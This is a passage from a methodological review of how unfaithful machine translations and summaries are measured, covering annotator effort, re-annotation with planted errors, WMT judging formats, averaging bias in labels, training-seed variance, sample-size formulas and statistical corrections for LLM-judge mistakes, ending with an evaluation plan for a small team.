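Newer models may match human annotators more closely. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* reports an average F1 of 55 between GPT-5.2 and professional annotators on 225 translated test questions in nine languages, under a stricter matching rule. F1 ranged from 34 to 78 across languages. Only one person annotated each language, so these scores cannot be compared with agreement between human annotators.

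### Time and skill

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, tested how much the choice of annotators matters. Two new groups annotated English–Russian texts from WMT24, each with one human translation and seven machine translations. One group, evaluators with good English who didn't need to have worked as translators, used ESA. The other, 13 professional translators, used the researchers' own method, RATE, which has five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

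| Annotators | Median time per passage | Errors marked | Major errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24 annotators, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| New evaluators, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The new evaluators marked five times as many errors as the WMT24 annotators using nearly the same method, so skill and time seem to matter more than the choice between ESA and MQM. The professional translators took more than twice as long but found hardly any more major errors. Careful evaluators without professional training may therefore be good enough for measuring serious unfaithfulness. The translators' extra time seems to have been useful for assessing style and small changes of meaning.

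The WMT24 annotators' scores couldn't reliably separate seven of the eight sets of translations, while the professional translators' scores sorted the eight into seven groups. When marked errors were counted with MQM-style weights, the human translation ranked first based on the WMT24 annotators' markings and third based on the professional translators'. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators but less fluent.

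Annotators who mark more errors aren't always better, because a strict annotator can mark harmless choices. The study also covers only one language pair. Still, 34 seconds seems too short for anyone to check a paragraph for wrong numbers, additions and missing content.

### Second passes and suggested errors

Having someone review the first set of error marks can catch errors that were missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review their own marks, another person's or an automatic system's. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and they didn't know where the original ones came from.

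Annotators who reviewed their own work deleted only about 10% of the errors they had marked, but added new ones equal to 30% of the original number in Chinese–English and 41% in English–German. Most of the benefit seems to have come from finding errors they had missed. Agreement between separate annotators also improved. In English–German, F1 for the marked characters rose from 32 after one pass to 39 when both sets of annotations had gone through a second.

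Starting from an automatic system's error marks takes less human work, because each passage needs only one human pass. The translators in this part of the experiment added about twice as many error marks as the system had suggested. In nearly every comparison, their annotations agreed more closely with the reviewed human annotations than did those of annotators who started from scratch. They also took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German.

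Annotators may accept suggestions without checking them. To test this, Riley and colleagues marked random words as major errors where none of the three original annotators had found anything wrong. These false marks looked like part of a colleague's work.

| Planted errors | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged, average across annotators | 12.8% | 24.8% |
| Kept unchanged, median annotator | 8.8% | 13.5% |
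| Deleted, average | 82.3% | 70.8% |

Most annotators removed nearly all of them, but one English–German annotator kept 79%. The test used only one document in each language pair, so the rates are rough. The annotators were also experienced professionals, and less experienced ones might keep more.

Some apparent improvements are hard to interpret when annotators start from machine suggestions. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan in which annotators using ESA marked 1.6 errors per passage with machine suggestions and 0.5 without them. The suggestions probably helped annotators find real errors, but keeping false suggestions would also raise the count. Two annotators who start from the same suggestions can also agree more without judging better. A few planted errors in each batch would show which annotators rely on the suggestions too much.

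### Side-by-side judging at WMT

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found that annotators agreed with each other more when they marked errors in two translations of the same source side by side than when they judged each one alone. An error in one translation makes it easier to notice the same error in the other, and the annotator has to read the source only once.

WMT25 still judged translations one at a time. It evaluated 60 systems and ran human evaluations for half of its 30 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Professional annotators used ESA for most of these pairs and MQM for two. The sources were whole documents of several paragraphs.

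For the 2026 round, the organisers changed to a side-by-side form of ESA. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Contrastive ESA*. Annotators see several translations of a document, mark the errors in each one and score each passage in steps of five points. The instructions are fairly strict about faithfulness:

- Any unsupported extra text is a major error.
- A translation in the wrong language gets a score of 0.
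- If the translation leaves out important content, the annotator marks a special "missing" tag.

The researchers tested the method on English–Japanese translations by nine systems and one human translator. With three translations on the screen, the average time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. But the annotators also marked fewer errors per passage, 1.5 instead of 1.9. The time per marked error fell by only 13%, so part of the time saving may have come from less careful annotation, though nobody checked whether the missing marks would have been real errors.

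A strong translation could also lower the scores of translations shown next to it. Zouhar and colleagues found an average drop of about half a point, which is too little to matter for most rankings.

WMT (2026) also plans to use dynamic sampling in its 2026 contest, in which software sends annotators more translations from the leading systems as results come in. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) studied such methods in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. In one version, the chance of choosing a system is inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader gets about five times as many judgements as the system in fifth place. This is a good way to find the best system but is less useful for studying weak ones, such as a model trained on very little data, because their error rates will be based on the fewest judgements.

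An appendix to *In the Blind (2026)*, a paper on building reference translations, lists 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems in the released data. Of the errors, 49% are major, but none is labelled by type. A major error could be an invented sentence, a wrong number or a phrase that is merely confusing, so the data can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate unless someone classifies the errors by type.

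WMT also uses these judgements to test automatic metrics, but it can't always find enough annotators. WMT (2026) dropped English–Korean from its metrics test because it couldn't get human evaluations for that pair.

### Four ways to judge a summary

Annotators judge the faithfulness of a whole summary, or of each sentence, word or claim in it. For example, the item about Ana Ruiz's bakery in Leeds says that it employed 12 people and closed in 2023. A summary that reads "Ana Ruiz opened a bakery in Leeds. It had 20 employees and closed in 2023" gives the wrong number of employees.

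| Method | What the annotator records | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary, yes or no | Unfaithful | 0% |
| Sentence by sentence | The second sentence is wrong | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Claim by claim | The number of employees is wrong | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Marked words | "20" is wrong | 14 of 15, or 93% |

The same error makes the summary look entirely unfaithful or almost perfect, so rates from studies that used different methods aren't comparable.

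Judging a whole summary is quick, and a yes-or-no label fits the usual rule that one unsupported statement makes a summary unfaithful. A rating from 1 to 5 is harder to interpret because annotators may deduct different numbers of points for the same error. Judging each sentence shows roughly where an error is. Marking individual words, as Maynez and colleagues did, shows exactly where it is, but works poorly when every word is in the source and only the connection between them is wrong. Checking each claim handles such cases better, but it takes longer, and annotators first have to agree on how to split the text.

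Summaries of long texts are harder to check, because a person may have to search a whole story or research paper for the evidence. Krishna and colleagues published the LongEval guidelines for evaluating such summaries in 2023. They found that 73% of 162 papers on summarising long texts had no human evaluation of the models' summaries. In their own tests on stories and medical papers, annotators judged short units such as clauses instead of giving each summary one score. The standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8. Part of this drop may come from averaging, because an average of many small judgements varies less than a single overall impression.

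LongEval also suggests judging only some of the units to save time. Scores from half the units gave a similar ranking of summaries to scores from the full set (a Kendall correlation of 0.89). This works for comparing systems, but not for deciding whether a particular summary is safe to use, because an annotator who reads a random half of the units will miss a single wrong clause half the time.

### Averaging bias

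Annotators who give a whole summary a yes-or-no label are supposed to check every sentence and reject the summary if any sentence is unsupported. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether they do. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0 under this strict rule, but its sentence judgements average 0.67, and an annotator with a generally good impression may call it faithful.

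The datasets had no human labels for single sentences, so the researchers used five open language models to judge each sentence against the source. They combined each model's judgements by taking either the lowest, as the strict rule requires, or the average. They measured how well each result correlated with the datasets' labels for whole summaries.

The table gives the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B. The second-to-last column gives the share of summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges found at least one unsupported sentence. The last column shows how many of the sentences that all five flagged in these summaries were unsupported, according to a person who checked a sample.

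| Dataset | Correlation, lowest | Correlation, average | Labelled faithful but flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the average matched the labels better than the strict rule did for all five judges. On the other two datasets it did for only three, and most gaps were small. Zhang and colleagues showed by simulation that a small gap doesn't rule out the bias. With summaries like those in AggreFact-CNN, the gap was only 0.03 even when 60% of the simulated labels followed the average instead of the strict rule.

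Mistakes by the judges could explain a higher correlation with the average than with the strict rule, which uses the lowest score. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence, the lowest score drops to zero while the average barely changes. The researchers calculated how many mistakes would be enough to produce a misleading result, then had a person label 492 sentences. All five judges made fewer mistakes than this threshold. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset.

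The confirmed errors are more convincing than the correlations because they show directly that some summaries labelled faithful contain unsupported statements. HaluEval's 20,000 examples are weaker evidence about annotators than their number suggests, because the summaries labelled faithful are CNN/DailyMail references. The labels may therefore reflect how the dataset was built rather than how people judge faithfulness.

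AggreFact-Other is part of LLM-AggreFact, so LLM-AggreFact has the same problem as the WMT labels. A check is marked wrong when it finds an error that the annotators missed. Good checks may therefore have higher specificity than measured, and a lenient check can gain accuracy by missing the same errors as the annotators. A model trained on such labels may also learn that one wrong sentence in a good summary is acceptable.

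Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern inside single sentences, although labelling each sentence separately should reduce the bias because the annotator can't balance a wrong sentence against several good ones. On two datasets with human labels for each sentence, every judge's average judgement across separate claims matched those labels better than its lowest judgement did. Some sentences labelled faithful contained an unsupported claim. Annotators who label whole sentences can therefore still miss errors in long ones, such as a wrong date between two correct names, unless they check each claim separately.

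## Testing whether less training data caused more errors

Few of the studies described so far changed only the number of labelled examples. SMaLL100, for instance, was trained on far less parallel text than M2M-100, but it also had a shallower decoder and was trained with a teacher model. A direct test would be to fine-tune one pretrained model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples, keep everything else the same, and count the unfaithful outputs of each version.

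*SCOPE* (2025) comes close to testing this for summarisation. It compares 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on half of a training set to the same models fine-tuned on all of it. On XSum, using the full set raised the average AlignScore from 56.2 to 56.4 for Llama 2 and left it at 57.3 for Mistral. On SAMSum's chat conversations, the score rose from 80.5 to 82.6 for Llama 2 and from 81.9 to 82.5 for Mistral. ROUGE-L rose in all four cases. Doubling the labelled data therefore made the summaries more like the references but hardly more faithful, as measured by AlignScore. But half of XSum is still about 100,000 examples, so the result is a poor guide to what happens with 100.

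### Keeping everything else the same

If a team compares a model trained on 100 carefully written references with one trained on 10,000 collected from the web, it can't separate the effect of quantity from that of quality. It is better to check or correct one large pool of references first, then draw all the training sets from it at random. With a noisy dataset like XSum, the team could run the test on both the original and the corrected references, since adding more of the original ones may make a model less faithful, while adding more corrected ones may make it more faithful.

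Training time is harder to equalise. Suppose each training step uses 32 examples. In 2,000 steps, each example is used 640 times if the set has 100 examples, but only about 6 times if it has 10,000. If the team instead allows six passes through each set, the model with 100 examples gets only 19 steps and may barely change. A reasonable compromise is to train every model for the same number of steps, save several versions along the way and report the error rate for each. The team can then see whether the effect of having less data depends on when training stopped.

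Wan and Bansal used a different stopping rule in their few-shot test. They stopped training after ten passes through the data without improvement on a validation set and kept the version with the best result, so training time could differ between training set sizes. A team that keeps the best version should not judge it by ROUGE alone, and should count the validation examples as labelled data.

Every model should also use the same method for choosing output tokens, because the number of partial translations considered can change the hallucination rate. Choosing tokens partly at random adds further variation. In one case reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Always choosing the most probable token removes the variation that comes from generation,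 but not the variation that comes from training.

### Training each model more than once

Random variation from training can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, using the same data and settings. They changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some of the starting values. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect they had measured from changing the data or the training method.

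Testing on more questions wouldn't have solved the problem. The usual margin of error for a test of 1,000 questions was 3.4 points either way, but that covers only the choice of questions. To find how many training runs each condition needs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula:

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between their runs, 4.4 points, and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. They would have needed about 11 runs per condition to detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. These numbers are rough because they come from three runs, two of which had almost the same score. Faithfulness may also vary less than accuracy on reasoning questions, but that would need to be checked.

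When labels are few, results also depend on which examples are chosen. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) found that most papers on the subject reported that randomness had a significant effect, with differences in performance as high as 90%. Some found that results became less stable with more labels. A team should therefore draw several random training sets of each size, rather than only retrain on the same 100 examples with new seeds.

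Checking more outputs from one run is no substitute for more runs. If a team checks $N$ outputs spread evenly over $R$ runs, the standard error of the average error rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the error rate and $s$ is how much the true rate varies between runs. Suppose $p$ is 4% and $s$ is 1 percentage point. Checking 1,200 outputs from one run gives a standard error of 1.1 points, while checking 200 from each of six runs gives 0.7. Even with unlimited outputs from a single run, it would never fall below 1 point.

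### What to report with the error rate

A model trained on 100 examples might have the lowest error rate because it copies the first sentence of every article. Goyal and colleagues found that errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries were closely related to the amount of copying during training. When BART suddenly began to copy less, its error rate rose. A team should report how much each model copies, and ideally compare its faithfulness with the level expected from that amount of copying.

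The team should report errors per sentence as well as per output, so that differences in length don't distort the comparison. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) examines how faithfulness can vary between the parts of a long summary.

The team should also count omissions and collect a general quality rating, since a model can avoid errors by leaving out the difficult parts. The model trained on fewer labels hasn't done better if it makes half as many errors but readers find its summaries useless.

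### How many outputs to check

Rare errors need large samples. To compare two models with true error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of outputs to check from each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test with a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

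| True error rates | Outputs to check per model |
|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |

These figures assume perfect labels and ignore the variation between training runs, so the real requirements are higher. Popov and colleagues' careful evaluators took about 2.5 minutes per passage. At that speed, checking enough passages from two models to distinguish a 0.5% error rate from a 1% error rate would take nearly 400 hours.

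Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that a model is safe. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance that 300 outputs contain no errors is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A team that finds none in 300 can therefore rule out rates much above 1%, but not a rate slightly below it. At that rate, a hospital that translates 100,000 leaflets could still produce hundreds with errors.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

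An automatic detector can check thousands of outputs, but its mistakes distort the comparison. For example, if 20 of 1,000 outputs are unfaithful, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 16 of the 20, but also 49 of the 980 faithful outputs. The observed rate would be 6.5% instead of 2%. Doubling the number of unfaithful outputs to 40 would raise the observed rate by less than a quarter, to 8%.

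Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that judge other models' outputs. It correctly converts 6.5% back to 2% and 8% back to 4% only if the sensitivity and specificity are right for the model being tested.

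The table adds a third case, in which the detector's specificity is lower for one model. The last column shows what happens if the team uses 0.95 for all three.

| True rate | Specificity | Observed rate | Corrected rate, assuming 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.95 | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 0.95 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 0.92 | 9.4% | 5.9% |

The models in the first and last rows are equally faithful, but the correction divides the false gap between them by 0.75, which widens it. The same problem could easily arise when comparing training-set sizes. A summarisation model trained on 10,000 examples may paraphrase more than one trained on 100, and some detectors give paraphrases lower scores. More data would then appear to cause errors that don't exist. A correction measured in English may also be wrong for Bengali.

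Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports an extreme case with real models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but the raw labels from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any result in its favour. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting each model separately gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and reporting both with intervals.

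Even a separate correction needs many human labels when errors are rare. If people check 200 faithful outputs and the detector correctly leaves 95% of them unflagged, its true specificity could plausibly be between about 0.92 and 0.98. For an observed rate of 6.5%, that range gives corrected rates from below zero to nearly 6%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a simple way to include this uncertainty, which is to draw new values for the sensitivity, specificity and observed rate 10,000 times, apply the formula each time and report the middle 95% of the results.

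It may be better to estimate the error rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected automatic rate is more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels. By their formula, the detector in the example would help only if the true error rate were between about 13% and 67%, even if it were run on unlimited outputs. At a true rate of 2%, the human labels alone would give a far more precise estimate.

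### Combining human and automatic labels

Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of label without relying on the detector to be accurate. People check a random sample of outputs, and the detector checks those and many more. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$h + \lambda\,(d_{\text{rest}} - d_{\text{sample}})$$

where $h$ is the error rate that people find in the sample, $d_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the same outputs that the detector flags, and $d_{\text{rest}}$ is the share it flags among the others. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the detector gets.

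Suppose people check 200 outputs and find errors in 5% of them. The detector flags 11% of the same 200 outputs but only 8% of another 5,000. The sample probably contains more bad outputs than usual, so the estimate should be lower than 5%. If the weight given to the detector's correction, $\lambda$, is 0.4, the estimate is $5 + 0.4 \times (8 - 11)$, or 3.8%. False alarms don't bias the estimate, because they raise both of the detector's figures. If the detector is useless, $\lambda$ should be close to zero, which keeps the estimate close to the rate people found.

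*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested this method on translations from six WMT datasets, using quality scores instead of error rates. With only GEMBA's automatic scores, the 95% intervals for the difference between two systems contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding 20 to 200 human scores brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from the human scores alone.

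With plenty of extra outputs, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the automatic and human scores. The detector in the example would save about 56% of the labels at a true error rate of 20%, but only about 18% at 2%. For comparisons between two translation systems, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their automatic scores and the differences in their human scores. Gao and colleagues found averages of only 0.17 to 0.25 for this correlation across all the metrics they tested, and a correlation of 0.25 saves just 6% of the labels.

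They also recommend testing both systems on the same source texts, which requires no extra work. With human scores alone, using different texts increased the variance of the estimated difference between the systems by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

A team can also use the detector to choose which outputs people check. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) suggest grouping outputs by their automatic score, sampling from each group in proportion to its size, and weighting the human results by group size. With outputs sorted into ten groups, adding the best correction of the kind described above reduced the average squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. Grouping is also easier to explain than a correction.

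When errors are rare, checking extra flagged outputs can help more. Suppose the detector flags 400 of a model's 5,000 outputs, and the team can afford to check 500:

| Group | Share of all outputs | Checked | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8% | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 92% | 350 | 3 | 0.9% |

The estimated rate is $0.08 \times 40\% + 0.92 \times 0.9\%$, or about 4%. Dividing 63 errors by 500 would give 12.6%, which is three times too high. The margin of error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 for 500 outputs chosen at random. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three errors the detector missed, and a few more or fewer would change the result noticeably. Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling can backfire when the automatic scores are wrong with high confidence, because too few labels then go to the groups where the errors are.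 A team should therefore always check some unflagged outputs as well as the flagged ones.

### A plan for a small team

Suppose a team can afford about 60 hours of careful checking, or 1,440 outputs at 2.5 minutes each. It could use them like this:

1. Before training, write down what counts as an error, and choose one main comparison, such as 100 examples against 10,000. Decide how large a difference would matter.
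2. Check or correct a pool of references, and set aside test texts that no model will train on.
3. Draw six random sets of 10,000 examples. From each, take 1,000 at random, and from those take 100. Train one model on each set, with a new seed for each of the six draws and the same number of steps throughout. This makes 18 models.
4. Have the three models from each draw process the same 1,000 test texts, with different texts for each draw. Run the detector on everything, and record copying, length and general quality.
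5. From each draw, choose 80 texts for people to check, 30 of them from texts where the detector flagged at least one of the three outputs and 50 from the rest. People judge all three outputs for each text without knowing which model wrote them, and also mark omissions.
6. Weight the results by group size, and calculate the difference in error rate between the 100-example and 10,000-example models for each draw.
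7. Report all six differences, their average and its interval. Also report the detector's sensitivity and specificity for each training-set size.

At least six draws are needed for complete agreement to be significant at the 5% level. If the number of training labels made no difference, all six draws would show a difference in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time, compared with about 6% for five draws. Gao and colleagues found that the usual test for prediction-powered estimates is unreliable with very few labels. With 20 labels, its false positive rate in simulations was 7% to 12% instead of 5%, while the rate for a test that randomly reverses the signs of the differences stayed close to 5%.

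With 480 checked outputs for each training-set size, the team has a fair chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, provided the rate doesn't vary much between runs. It has little chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%. If only severe hallucinations matter and they are that rare, the team could test on deliberately difficult texts, but the resulting rates would not apply to ordinary use.

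The plan also needs far more labels than many teams have. If the pool holds only 10,000 references, the six largest sets will be identical, and only the seeds will differ. A team working on a language with 500 labelled examples can't run the test in that language. It could only use a language with more data as an imperfect stand-in, as Qiu and colleagues did with English.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the number of labels has no effect. If the 100-example models' error rate is 1 point higher on average, with an interval from 2 points lower to 4 points higher, the test was too small to show whether training on fewer labels causes more errors.
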